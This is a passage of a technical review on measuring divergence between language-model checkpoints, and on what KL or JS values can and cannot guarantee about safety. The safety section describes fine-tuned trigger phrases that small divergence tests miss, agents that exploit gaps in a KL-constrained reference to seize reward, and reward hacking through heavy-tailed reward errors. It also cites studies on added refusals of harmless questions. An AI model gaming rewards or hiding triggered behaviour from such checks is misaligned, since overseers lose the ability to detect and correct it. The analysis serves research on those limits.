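Following the path more than doubled the correlation compared with using the metric at one prompt. The choice of output metric mattered much less. Replacing the Fisher metric with Euclidean distance between probabilities lowered the correlations by only about 0.03 to 0.05. The Fisher metric's small advantage is partly due to using KL as the standard of comparison, since the Fisher metric approximates KL.

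One of the messages was "someone stole my card can you shut it down". Replacing "you" with "Vous" made Qwen reply in French, the largest change in output among the 50 versions of that message. This edit ranked second by path length but only 26th by the metric at the original prompt.

The midpoint between two tokens' embeddings represents no token, and both models were unusually sensitive there. The typical length of the change at the midpoint was about four times its value at the ends in GPT-2, and 1.6 times in Qwen. A straight path through such a region may be much longer than the shortest path, which makes the absolute path length harder to interpret. Path length still works well for ranking edits, because the correlation is high.

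Cavanagh and colleagues tested only two small models, made only single-token edits, and measured only the first token of the reply. Some of the 200 messages were near-duplicates, which makes the statistical errors slightly larger than reported.

### What the metric costs to compute

Measuring the path length in this experiment took six passes through the model with derivatives for each pair of prompts, while an exact KL takes one ordinary pass per prompt. Computing the divergence directly is also simpler for hidden states if a researcher already knows which change to test. The researcher can make the change, run the remaining layers and compute the divergence. This method works for large changes too, and it doesn't require choosing a path.

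The metric is more useful when the researcher doesn't know which change to test, for example when looking for the directions that affect the output most. One calculation at the original prompt could also rank many edits without running them, but the metric did this clearly better than Euclidean distance only for GPT-2. There, its correlation with the actual effect of an edit was 0.35, compared with 0.06 for Euclidean distance. For Qwen, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.21.

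Computing all of G is practical for GPT-2 Small but not for much larger models. According to Wang and colleagues, building J alone for a model with 8 billion parameters would take thousands of derivative calculations at every steering step. Their approximation keeps about a thousand likely tokens and 50 directions, and needs a few hundred partial passes through the model per case. Picozzi avoids building the matrix by calculating only its product with chosen vectors, but the full calculation fit on a single graphics card only for models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

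Numerical precision matters too, because the largest and smallest effects in G differ by a factor of 100,000 or more. Picozzi computed steering directions for two Pythia models in both 16-bit and 32-bit precision. The cosine similarity between the two versions, ignoring sign, was between 0.06 and 0.54, so the lower precision substantially changed the direction.

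## How do averaging, smoothing and sampling change the number?

Two teams can compare the same checkpoints with the same divergence and still get different numbers, or rank two models in opposite orders. A divergence such as KL compares one pair of distributions, but a language model produces a new distribution at every position in every text. So each team has to choose the texts and combine thousands of values into one. Many teams also have to replace zeros or estimate the divergence from samples.

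### Prompts and preceding text

Suppose fine-tuning changes model E mainly on chemistry questions. KL(base ‖ E) averages 0.50 nats per token on those questions and 0.01 on everything else. For model F, KL(base ‖ F) is 0.05 on every kind of prompt. A team whose prompts are 2 per cent chemistry gets 0.02 for E and concludes that F has drifted further. A team whose prompts are half chemistry gets 0.26 for E and concludes that E has drifted further. The ranking reverses when the share of chemistry questions passes about 8 per cent.

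The text after the prompt matters too, because each prediction depends on all the tokens before it. Suppose every response begins with token A or token B, and the base model chooses B with probability 0.1 and the tuned model with probability 0.5. After A, their predictions are identical. After B, the base model gives two possible continuations 0.5 each, while the tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. KL(base ‖ tuned) is 0.37 nats at the first token and, if that token was B, 0.51 at the second. The total over both tokens averages 0.42 nats in text sampled from the base model, where B comes first a tenth of the time, and 0.62 in text sampled from the tuned model, where B comes first half the time.

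Only 0.42 is the KL divergence between the two models' whole responses. The reason is the chain rule, which Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, prove for language models:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₜ E[KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ)], averaged over preceding text written by P

P and Q are the two models' distributions over whole responses, and pₜ and qₜ are their predictions for token t given the preceding text. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log ratio for the response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. Averaging that sum over responses from P gives the formula, so the preceding text must come from the model in the first argument. For KL(tuned ‖ base), that is the tuned model, and the divergence in this example is 0.69.

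The 0.62 measures how differently the base model would continue the tuned model's text. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but it is not a divergence between whole responses in either direction. Meng and colleagues use the tuned model's text for a similar purpose, to see where the base model would have to change to imitate the tuned model.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence does not add up

Token-level JS values don't generally add up to the JS between whole responses. If JS is 0.005 nats at each of 1,000 tokens, the values sum to 5 nats, but the JS between whole responses can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

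JS measures how much a token reveals about which model wrote it, starting from even odds. After the first few tokens, the odds are usually no longer even. In the two-token example, a response that begins with B is five times as likely to come from the tuned model, so the second token has less left to reveal. Meng and colleagues derive an exact sum that takes this into account. It replaces the equal weights in JS with α and 1 − α, where α is the probability that P wrote the preceding text:

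JS_α(p, q) = α KL(p ‖ m) + (1 − α) KL(q ‖ m), where m = αp + (1 − α)q

This is called a skew Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. After B, the base model's weight α is 1/6, and the skew divergence at the second token is 0.064, compared with 0.102 for ordinary JS. The first token adds 0.102, and B begins 30 per cent of the responses when half come from each model. The exact total is therefore 0.102 + 0.3 × 0.064 = 0.121, while using ordinary JS at both tokens would give 0.132. The gap tends to widen in longer texts, because α approaches 0 or 1 as it becomes clear which model wrote the text. The average token-level JS can still describe a typical position, but multiplying it by the number of tokens doesn't give the JS between responses.

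### Per token or per response

Even after choosing KL, a team can report either the sum over a response or the average per token, and the two can rank models differently when their responses differ in length. A model with a KL of 0.01 nats per token and 2,000-token responses has a total of 20 nats, while one with 0.05 nats per token and 200-token responses has a total of 10.

There are also two ways to average KL over tokens. Suppose one response has 1,000 tokens with a KL of 0.01 each, and another has 10 tokens with a KL of 0.5 each. Pooling all the tokens gives an average of about 0.015. Averaging within each response and then across the two gives 0.255, because the short response counts as much as the long one.

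### When a few tokens carry the change

An average can hide the most important changes if they occur at only a few positions. Meng and colleagues found this pattern in two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, an open Alibaba model, trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. One was trained with DAPO and the other with SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained method. On AIME 2024 competition problems, the JS divergence between the base and trained models was near zero at more than 83 per cent of positions for DAPO and more than 98 per cent for SimpleRL.

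To test whether the remaining positions mattered, the researchers had the base model write solutions but drew the next token from the trained model wherever JS exceeded a threshold. They also did the reverse, putting tokens from the base model into the trained model's solutions.

| Experiment on AIME 2024 | Changed tokens per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
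| SimpleRL tokens in base model's text | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| Base tokens in SimpleRL's text | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO tokens in base model's text | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| Base tokens in DAPO's text | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

A few per cent of the tokens were enough to add or remove almost the whole benefit of training. This is strong evidence that the high-divergence positions matter, but it doesn't mean the base model needs help with only 38 tokens, because the procedure runs the trained model at every position to find where their predictions differ. The comparison between trained models also depends on the unit. In the table, the base model needed about twice as large a share of tokens from DAPO as from SimpleRL, but more than seven times as many tokens.

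Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model on 42,000 examples distilled from another model produced larger changes and affected many more positions, so the concentration isn't common to all fine-tuning.

When change is this uneven, the mean and a high percentile can rank models differently. A model with a KL of 1 nat at 2 per cent of positions and zero elsewhere has a mean of 0.02 and a 99th percentile of 1. A model with a KL of 0.03 everywhere has a higher mean but a far lower 99th percentile. The maximum is even more sensitive to rare changes, but it tends to rise with the number of tokens examined, so maxima are comparable only between samples of similar size.

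Meng and colleagues found a case where two ways of summarising drift disagree when they trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO. This method limits how much each round of training can encourage a token's probability to rise, and they set the limit at 20 per cent for one copy and 28 per cent for the other. The tighter limit left more positions almost unchanged, but it also produced higher values at the high percentiles of JS divergence. The looser limit therefore caused more drift when measured by the number of changed positions, but less when measured by a high percentile.

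The mean also depends on which part of the response a team measures. In the 32-billion-parameter models, JS was highest on average near the start of a response, fell in the middle and rose slightly at the end. Measuring only the first few dozen tokens would therefore overstate the average for the whole response.

At positions where JS exceeded 0.1, the trained model's most likely token was usually among the base model's top three. Only about 5 per cent of DAPO's most likely tokens had a probability below 0.01 in the base model. This suggests that large changes to very unlikely tokens, which make the two directions of KL disagree most, were uncommon at these positions. But the 0.1 threshold would exclude a change like the one in model B, where a rare token becomes 21 times as likely and JS is only 0.006.

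### Zeros and truncation

A zero in q can make KL(p ‖ q) infinite, and researchers often create zeros by saving only each model's most likely tokens. They then have to give the missing tokens some probability, and KL depends heavily on how much.

Suppose a token has probability 0.01 under p and is missing from the saved list for q. One option is to give it a small fixed probability, or floor. Another is to mix q with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The token contributes 0.01 × log(0.01/q) to KL(p ‖ q):

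| Treatment of the missing token | Probability under q | Contribution to KL(p ‖ q), nats |
|---|---|---|
| Floor of 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 0.161 |
| 1% uniform mass over 50,257 tokens | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.108 |
| Floor of 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.069 |

Ten such tokens would add 1.6 nats under the first treatment and 0.7 under the last. The effect of adding uniform mass also depends on vocabulary size. With GPT-OSS-20B's 201,088 tokens, the same 1 per cent would add 0.122 nats for one missing token instead of 0.108.

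*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* uses a probability floor of 10⁻⁹ in its depth curves. For each layer, it combines the 256 most likely tokens from the logit lens with the 256 most likely from the final output, fills in missing probabilities with the floor, rescales both lists to sum to one and computes KL(layer ‖ final). If the two lists share no tokens, the KL is log 10⁹ minus the entropy of the layer's list, or between 15.2 and 20.7 nats. With a floor of 10⁻⁵, it would be between 6.0 and 11.5 nats. In early layers, where the lists may overlap very little, the height of the curve can therefore depend more on the floor than on the network.

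Saving probabilities for only a short list of tokens also makes a flat distribution look more certain than it is. In a uniform distribution over GPT-2's vocabulary, any 256 tokens hold 0.5 per cent of the probability. Rescaling their probabilities to sum to one lowers the entropy from 10.8 nats to 5.5.

JS is much less sensitive to the floor, because the midpoint always includes half of p. The missing token with probability 0.01 contributes 0.00347 nats to JS with a floor of 10⁻⁹ and 0.00343 with a floor of 10⁻⁵. Meng and colleagues chose JS partly for this reason and partly to prevent a few extreme values from dominating their statistics.

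But JS isn't immune to truncation. Meng and colleagues computed it after top-p truncation, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen share (here 0.7), discards the rest and rescales. This can erase a real difference or create a large one:

| Base model | Trained model | JS before truncation | JS after truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.75, 0.25) | (0.98, 0.02) | 0.066 | 0 |
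| (0.69, 0.31) | (0.71, 0.29) | 0.0002 | 0.122 |

In the first row, truncation leaves only the first token in both models. In the second, it removes the second token from the trained model but not from the base model, which pushes a negligible difference past the 0.1 threshold and would make KL(base ‖ trained) infinite. The truncated distributions are the right ones for studying the text that these models produce, since the researchers also sampled with top-p truncation. They repeated the measurement with estimates of the full distributions and again found little change at most positions, so truncation doesn't explain the overall pattern. However, the exact shares of 83 and 98 per cent were measured on the truncated distributions.

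Histograms also need a rule for empty bins. In *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) compared the weights of hundreds of image networks by sorting them into 70 bins and adding the two directions of KL. They gave every bin a minimum probability ε but didn't state its value where they defined the measure. Their bins also span the full range of the data, so one extreme value could widen every bin and hide differences among ordinary values.

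Sometimes an explicit assumption determines the amount of smoothing. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) trained a network to predict the actions of simple simulated agents and reported the average KL between the true and predicted action probabilities. In the first experiment, each agent chose among five actions with its own fixed probabilities. The best possible predictor adds the same number to the count of every action before turning the counts into probabilities. That number is 0.01 for a population of agents that nearly always repeat one action, and 3 for a population with more varied behaviour. After one observation, the first predictor gives each unseen action a probability of about 0.01, and the second gives it 0.19. If the true probability of one of those actions is 0.2, that action contributes 0.61 nats to KL(true ‖ predicted) for the first predictor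 but only 0.01 for the second.

### Estimates from sampled tokens

Many training programs estimate KL from sampled tokens instead of computing it over the whole vocabulary. They draw a token from p, calculate a number using only that token's probabilities under p and q, and average over many tokens. The simplest such number is the log ratio, log(p/q). Its average approaches the true KL as the number of tokens grows, but individual values can be negative and vary widely.

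A common alternative is the k3 estimator, which Meng and colleagues credit to John Schulman and use in a training experiment. It records

r − 1 − log r, where r = q/p

Adding r − 1 doesn't bias the result, because r − 1 averages zero over tokens from p. With this term added, every value is positive or zero, like the rearranged KL terms for models A and B.

Which estimator is steadier depends on the models and on the direction of KL. For models A and B and their base, the standard deviations for one sampled token are:

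| Quantity | True value | Log ratio | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(base ‖ A) | 0.020 | 0.203 | 0.003 |
| KL(base ‖ B) | 0.017 | 0.097 | 0.536 |
| KL(B ‖ base) | 0.044 | 0.439 | 0.300 |

For model A, which only shifts probability between common tokens, k3 is about 70 times as precise as the log ratio. For KL(base ‖ B), it is less than a fifth as precise, because nearly all of the estimate comes from a token that the base model produces once in a thousand draws. A sample of 1,000 tokens misses that token 37 per cent of the time, and k3 then gives about 0.0002 instead of the true value of 0.017. Because all 1,000 values are tiny, the result looks like convincing evidence of no drift. The log ratio gives a much closer estimate of 0.020 for the same sample.

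A researcher who has both models' full predictions can avoid this problem by computing the exact KL at every position. By the chain rule, the only remaining sampling error comes from the choice of texts. Meng and colleagues measured drift by comparing the two models' predicted distributions, usually after top-p truncation, and used k3 only for training. They acknowledge that the sampled tokens used there may miss part of the distribution's structure.

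### False alarms

When researchers estimate distributions from counts, the divergence between two samples from the same source is almost never zero. Ba calculates the size of this effect for the Population Stability Index, which is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. If nothing has changed, the index averages about (r − 1)(1/n + 1/m) for samples of n and m items in r categories. With ten categories and 100 items in each sample, that is 0.18, a moderate change by the conventional thresholds. With 1,000 items in each sample, it is 0.018.

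A threshold should therefore depend on the sample sizes. According to Ba, with ten categories, chance alone would push the index above 0.338 5 per cent of the time for two samples of 100, and above 0.034 equally often for two samples of 1,000. An index of 0.05 would be statistically significant only with the larger samples, although the conventional label would be "little change" in both cases.

The formula also has to account for error in the reference distribution. Some tests assume that the researcher knows the reference exactly. If the reference is another sample of the same size, the random variation is twice as large as the test assumes. Ba shows that, with five categories, this raises the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 31.5 per cent, and simulations with 1,000 items per sample gave 31.6 per cent. Comparing how often each token occurs in two checkpoints' answers risks this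 error, because both sets of frequencies come from samples.

Ba's calculations assume that the items are independent, but tokens in the same response are not. One unusual response can supply hundreds of related tokens, so treating each as a separate observation makes the result look more certain than it is. Resampling whole prompts with their responses gives a more realistic margin of error. Testing many layers also raises the risk of a false alarm. With 32 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, one for each layer, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 81 per cent. Ba recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences.

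### Numerical noise

The same checkpoint can give slightly different outputs on the same prompt because computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of addition. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) studied one common source of these differences in *The Illusion of Equivalence*. Language models usually cache intermediate attention results for earlier tokens instead of recomputing them for every new token. Caching and recomputing are mathematically equivalent but add numbers in a different order.

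The researchers ran Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B on school mathematics problems with and without the cache. With 32-bit numbers, KL(cached ‖ uncached) averaged about 0.00000003 nats, and the two methods always chose the same tokens. With 16-bit numbers, KL averaged 0.11 to 0.12 nats, and about 1 per cent of tokens differed. Numerical precision therefore strongly affects the noise floor, which is the divergence between runs that should count as the same.

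In Chodavarapu and Xu's main experiment, also with 16-bit numbers, the average was 10.7 to 12.8 nats, about a hundred times higher. They attribute this to accumulated rounding errors, but a more likely explanation is that the two runs were no longer processing the same text. Each run continued from its own tokens, and in most pairs the first generated token already differed. One step later, the two versions of Mistral's hidden state at the first layer were almost at right angles (cosine similarity 0.015). Chodavarapu and Xu measured a rounding error of only about 0.04 per cent in the underlying sums, which could hardly have caused this difference by itself.

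The same problem may affect the smaller figure. If KL were about 10 or 11 nats at the 1 per cent of steps where the tokens differed and almost zero elsewhere, the average would be about 0.11. The true effect of 16-bit rounding on a fixed text could therefore be much lower. A researcher can measure this effect directly by running one checkpoint under both numerical settings on the same saved text.

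Chodavarapu and Xu also asked when rounding changes the model's choice of token. In eight of nine combinations of model and sampling method, responses whose tokens diverged early had a higher average KL, by 0.6 to 4.3 per cent. They conclude that closeness to a tie between two tokens matters more than the size of the divergence, and that uncertainty causes both the early change and the higher KL. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because runs that diverge early spend more steps reading different text, and that alone could raise the average KL.

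The conclusion is still sound. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.5001 and 0.4999 and rounding swaps them, the top-ranked token changes although KL is only 0.00000008 nats. If the probabilities move from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), KL(before ‖ after) is 0.23 nats, nearly three million times as large, but the top-ranked token stays the same. A researcher therefore can't use a noise floor in KL to determine how often repeated runs will produce different text.

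For some questions, separate training runs should count as the same, so the noise floor should include the drift between them. Gavrikov and Keuper trained small image classifiers several times, changing only the random seed. By their histogram measure, the drift between runs was below 0.00053 for ResNet-9 but as high as 0.026 for MobileNetv2. A drift of 0.01 between two versions of a network would therefore be about 20 times the noise floor for ResNet-9 but well within it for MobileNetv2.

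## What can a divergence say about safety?

Suppose a developer assesses a model and finds that one response in a million contains working instructions for a weapon. The developer then fine-tunes the model and, instead of repeating the assessment, reports a divergence of only 0.02 nats between the old and new versions. This limits how common harmful responses can have become, but the limit is looser than a reader might expect from such a small number. It depends on which divergence was used, how long the responses are and which prompts were used.

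### From a divergence to the rate of an event

Let P and Q be the two models' distributions over whole responses, and let E be the event that a response is harmful. Then

|P(E) − Q(E)| ≤ TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL/2)

The first inequality follows from the definition of total variation. The second is Pinsker's inequality, which holds for KL in nats, in either direction. When KL is 0.02, the bound is 0.1, which does not rule out a rise in harmful responses from one in a million to about one in ten.

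A sharper bound takes the base rate into account. An observer who learns only whether a response was harmful can't have more evidence about its source than an observer who reads all of it. The KL divergence between the two-outcome distributions (harmful or harmless) therefore can't exceed the full KL. If b is the base model's rate of harmful responses and x is the new model's,

x log(x/b) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − b)) ≤ KL(new ‖ base)

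Swapping x and b on the left gives the corresponding bound for KL(base ‖ new). Solving for x gives the highest possible new rate.

| Base rate | If KL(new ‖ base) = 0.02 | If KL(base ‖ new) = 0.02 | From √(KL/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.0029 | 0.020 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.165 | 0.170 | 0.20 |

For very rare events, KL(new ‖ base) gives by far the strongest guarantee of the three, though it still allows the weapon instructions to become about 2,900 times as common. It also rules out the new model doing anything the base model could never do, whereas a KL(base ‖ new) of 0.02 would allow an event that never occurs under the base model to occur 2 per cent of the time. For common events, the two directions of KL give nearly the same limit.

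Similar bounds hold for the other measures. For small changes, a KL of 0.02 corresponds to a Fisher–Rao distance of 0.2 and a JS of 0.005. At these values, a rate of one in a million could rise to at most 0.010 under Fisher–Rao and 0.014 under JS. Both limits lie between those from the two directions of KL.

These are worst cases, but a model can come very close to them. Model B raised a rare token's probability from 0.001 to 0.021, and its KL(B ‖ base) is 0.0441 nats. The highest probability possible for that token at that KL is also 0.021, because B took the extra probability almost evenly from all the other tokens.

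The developer is unlikely to know the base rate of harmful responses precisely. If a test of 1,000 responses found no harmful ones, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval. With a base rate of 0.3 per cent, a KL(new ‖ base) of 0.02 allows a new rate as high as 1.9 per cent.

### Longer responses and repeated use

If 0.02 nats is an average per token, the chain rule gives a total of 10 nats over a 500-token response, provided the new model wrote the text. As in the theorem on right-or-wrong rewards, a model can make an event of base probability b certain with a KL(new ‖ base) of only −log b, so 10 nats is enough to make certain an event that the base model produces with probability e^(−10), or about 0.00005. The one-in-a-million event could reach a probability of 76 per cent. If the 10 nats were KL(base ‖ new) instead, even an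 event that the base model never produces could reach 99.995 per cent.

Much of the KL from fine-tuning usually comes from harmless changes in wording, so most models will be far from these limits. But a developer who has only the total doesn't know how much of it came from wording.

A model that rarely misbehaves may still do so often across many responses. If model B's rare token stood for a harmful action, B would have an 88 per cent chance of taking that action at least once in 100 independent draws, compared with about 10 per cent for the base model. Similarly, if the probability of a harmful response rose from one in a million to 0.0029, the chance of at least one harmful response in a thousand would rise from 0.1 per cent to 94 per cent.

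### Prompts outside the measurement

All these bounds apply only to the prompts used to measure the divergence. Suppose fine-tuning leaves a model unchanged except on one prompt in a thousand, where a particular phrase makes it produce the one-in-a-million response every time. KL(new ‖ base) is 13.8 nats on those prompts and zero on the others, for an average of 0.014 nats. The bound still holds for the average, because the harmful rate across all prompts is 0.001, but it doesn't protect against a user who knows the phrase.

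A rarer trigger might not appear in the test. If one prompt in 100,000 contains it, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 99 per cent chance of missing it, and the measured divergence would then be zero. A larger sample would help with triggers that users hit by accident, but less with deliberate misuse, because people who want a harmful response don't choose their prompts at random.

### When the reference only imitates what people trust

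A KL limit can only keep a model near its reference. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a reference, such as a language model trained on human text, that imitates people the developer trusts. Training makes KL(people ‖ reference) small, but the reference can still give some probability to things those people would never do.

For example, suppose the people never take a certain action, while the imitator and the new model both take it 1 per cent of the time. KL(people ‖ imitator) is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation is good, and KL(new ‖ imitator) is zero. But KL(new ‖ people) is infinite, because the new model sometimes does something the people would never do.

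Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable agent would seek out such gaps. Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every program that might describe the people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. When something unprecedented happens, this imitator still assigns some probability to the people switching to a simple new behaviour. An agent can therefore wait for such an event and then switch to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. The total KL(agent ‖ imitator) is at most roughly the length of the program needed to describe the reward, the event and the search for that policy, plus a term that depends on the history so far and is harder to interpret. This limit doesn't grow with the time the agent spends on the new policy. More training data helps only by making the remaining unprecedented events more complicated, which happens extremely slowly.

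The theorem matters for safety only if nearly maximal reward is dangerous, for example because the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward. No real language model is an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and also served as the reference model for the teacher. The experiment capped the total KL(agent ‖ Mixtral) for each 256-token conversation at 10 or 20 nats.

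Because an empty reply from the student scored 0.5, the agent learned to send empty messages, and the student often sent empty replies. The first few empty messages accounted for most of the KL divergence. After those, Mixtral itself predicted more empty messages, so continuing to send them added very little. Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, rated the unmodified teacher above the agent 85 per cent of the time with the 10-nat limit and 89 per cent with the 20-nat limit.

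Longer conversations with the same total KL had a lower average KL per token, but the agent was silent about as often as in shorter ones under the 10-nat limit, and more often under the 20-nat limit. The average per token can therefore fall while behaviour stays the same or gets worse. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers think in terms of total KL. The experiment supports the theory's claim that simple behaviours need little KL, but silence is a mild failure, and the agent did not have to recognise an unprecedented event to find it.

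According to another of their theorems, total variation would make a worse training limit than KL. Total variation ignores how unlikely an action was under the reference, so the agent uses the whole limit to raise the probability of only the actions with the highest expected reward, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy. The limit still caps the probability of harm, but the agent has no reason to keep the probability of a rare harm below that cap.

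They also describe a more cautious imitator that would make a KL limit work. It considers several plausible models of the people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. The remaining probability goes to asking for help. If one of the models is correct, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. KL(new ‖ imitator) is then at least as large as KL(new ‖ people), so limiting the first also limits the second. Nobody knows how to build a practical version, and the agent would sometimes have to stop and wait for a person.

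### When the reward is wrong

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies a different weakness, which doesn't depend on the quality of the reference. The paper models the reward as the sum of true usefulness and an error, and examines the case where the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially as their size increases.

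For example, suppose the base model's rewards exceed any large value t with probability 1/t², so they exceed a million with probability 10⁻¹². A new model that raises this probability to one in 10,000 gains at least 100 in average reward, with a KL(new ‖ base) of 0.0017 nats. Raising the probability of rewards above 100 million to one in a million gives the same gain with a KL of 0.00002 nats. The average reward can thus rise without limit while KL approaches zero. If the extreme rewards are all error, this increase does not make the model more useful.

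This is consistent with the bounds on event rates, because the new model exploits the error in only one response in 10,000, or one in a million. KL limits how often an event happens but not how bad it is, and a developer who cares about average harm needs to know both.

With a light tail, the same strategy requires a very large KL divergence. If rewards exceeded t with probability e^(−t), producing a reward above a million once in 10,000 responses would require about 100 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that when error and usefulness are independent and both light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit, the best policy under a KL penalty becomes more and more useful as the penalty weakens. They doubt that error and usefulness are independent in practice.

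The two reward models they tested, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, appeared to be light-tailed. They also searched for text that the larger one would overrate. Using the best result in 1 per cent of responses would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. This is reassuring about those models, but the paper's conclusion is that the success of such training so far can't be due to KL alone. A reward with an upper limit would also prevent the extreme case.

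There is still a good case for the penalty. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximising reward without the penalty collapses a language model's varied output into a degenerate distribution. With the penalty, training approximates a Bayesian update in which the base model is the prior and the reward supplies the evidence. This explains why the penalty is sensible when the reward is good evidence about what people want, but the penalty doesn't correct a misleading reward.

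### A bound on the change in safety

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which reinforcement learning leaves safety unchanged. They study rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematics answer is correct. In the ideal case, KL-penalised training reweights the base model's responses by their chance of success. If success and safety are independent among the base model's possible responses to a prompt, this reweighting does not change the rate of safe responses.

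Without assuming independence, they prove that the safety rate for a prompt can change by at most the square root of χ²(new ‖ base), the divergence from which the small-change formula for KL came. This bound can be very loose. For model B, χ² is 0.40, so the bound allows the probability of the rare token to change by 0.63, but it actually changed by 0.02. The bound is loose because the last step of the proof replaces a factor that depends on the base rate with 1. Multiplying χ² by the variance of the event under the base model, b(1 − b), before taking the square root would give a bound of 0.02.

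The penalty in their own training runs is also too weak for the bound to guarantee much. The coefficient for the smaller models is 0.0001, so small that the ideal solution gives almost no probability to wrong answers. If each kind of response always succeeds or always fails, χ² is about 1/p − 1, where p is the base model's success rate. When the base model is right less than half the time, the bound exceeds 1 and therefore doesn't rule out any change in safety.

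The theory also describes the ideal response to each training prompt, and those prompts were mathematics problems. The effect on harmful requests depends on how the network generalises, which the theorem doesn't cover, so Cho and colleagues had to test that effect.

On about 1,400 unsafe prompts, the harmful share of responses fell by 3 percentage points on average after reinforcement learning and rose by 25 points after supervised fine-tuning. But on the largest of the five prompt sets, the share rose after reinforcement learning in four of the six models, in one case from 9.9 to 15.7 per cent. The overall average fell in large part because two mathematics models, which started at 62.6 per cent on that set, improved. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 32-billion-parameter model raised the share much more, to 27.5 and 50.3 per cent.

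### Does more divergence go with worse safety?

Comparisons between training methods don't show whether divergence itself predicts harm. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures both divergence and harm, comparing a small chat model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. One came from reinforcement learning, one from distillation and one from supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples. The table gives KL(reasoning model ‖ chat model) for whole responses, with neutral instructions, and the percentage-point change in each score.

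| | Reinforcement learning | Distillation | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL on ethics questions | 19.3 | 26.6 | 409.6 |
| Refusals of harmless ethics questions | +46.4 | +49.8 | +100.0 |
| KL on toxicity prompts | 345.7 | 357.4 | 474.2 |
| Toxicity | +11.7 | +11.4 | +28.4 |
| KL on news questions | 8.5 | 12.3 | 294.3 |
| Refusals of questions about later news | −15.2 | −15.7 | +28.3 |
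| Stereotyping (KL not measured) | +27.0 | +23.0 | −0.4 |

On ethics questions, unnecessary refusals increase with KL. On toxicity prompts, the largest KL coincides with by far the largest rise in toxicity. Kini and colleagues conclude that larger shifts often accompany larger losses of trustworthiness, but they describe their KL analysis as "diagnostic rather than causal".

Stereotyping doesn't fit this pattern. The supervised model had by far the largest KL on every set of prompts where KL was measured, but its stereotyping hardly changed, while the other two models' stereotyping more than doubled. The supervised model's stereotyping also rose the least under both kinds of instruction designed to provoke it.

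The news questions are the clearest evidence that a small divergence can accompany worse behaviour. Some concerned events after the models' training data ended, so a well-behaved model should often decline to answer them. The chat model declined 29 per cent of these. The reinforcement-learning and distilled models declined only about 14 per cent, although their KL values were smaller than the 13.4 nats between the chat model and its base. The supervised model declined 57 per cent, but this was not a clear improvement, because it also declined 59 per cent of questions about earlier news.

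The bounds explain why the small values did not guarantee safety. Halving the refusal rate in this way requires a KL(new ‖ base) of only 0.065 nats, and eliminating refusals requires 0.34. A measured value of 8.5 nats is therefore compatible with any refusal rate. The KL over the whole response would have to be a small fraction of a nat for a bound to usefully limit the change in refusal rate.

KL is hard to compare between rows because the toxicity task asked for about 150 words and the news task for a short answer. Kini and colleagues note that long reasoning adds to the total even if the final answer stays close to the chat model's. The three models are also not independent, since the reinforcement-learning model was built from the distilled one. This probably explains why their columns are so similar, and it leaves very little evidence for any general relationship between KL and safety.

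### Limiting divergence during training

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, varied the strength of a KL penalty and measured the effect on safety. They trained four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming and tested 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and willingness to accept shutdown. Supervised fine-tuning shifted the scores by an average of 5.0 percentage points in either direction, compared with 1.5 for reinforcement learning.

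After supervised fine-tuning, 28 of the 60 combinations of model and score improved, 30 got worse and two stayed the same. A large change in behaviour therefore did not indicate whether the model had become less safe overall.

Elcock and colleagues measured the shifts on two of the models with a more detailed set of scores. Adding a penalty on KL(tuned ‖ original) to supervised fine-tuning reduced these shifts.

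| Strength of KL penalty | Average shift, percentage points | Scores clearly shifted, out of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 |

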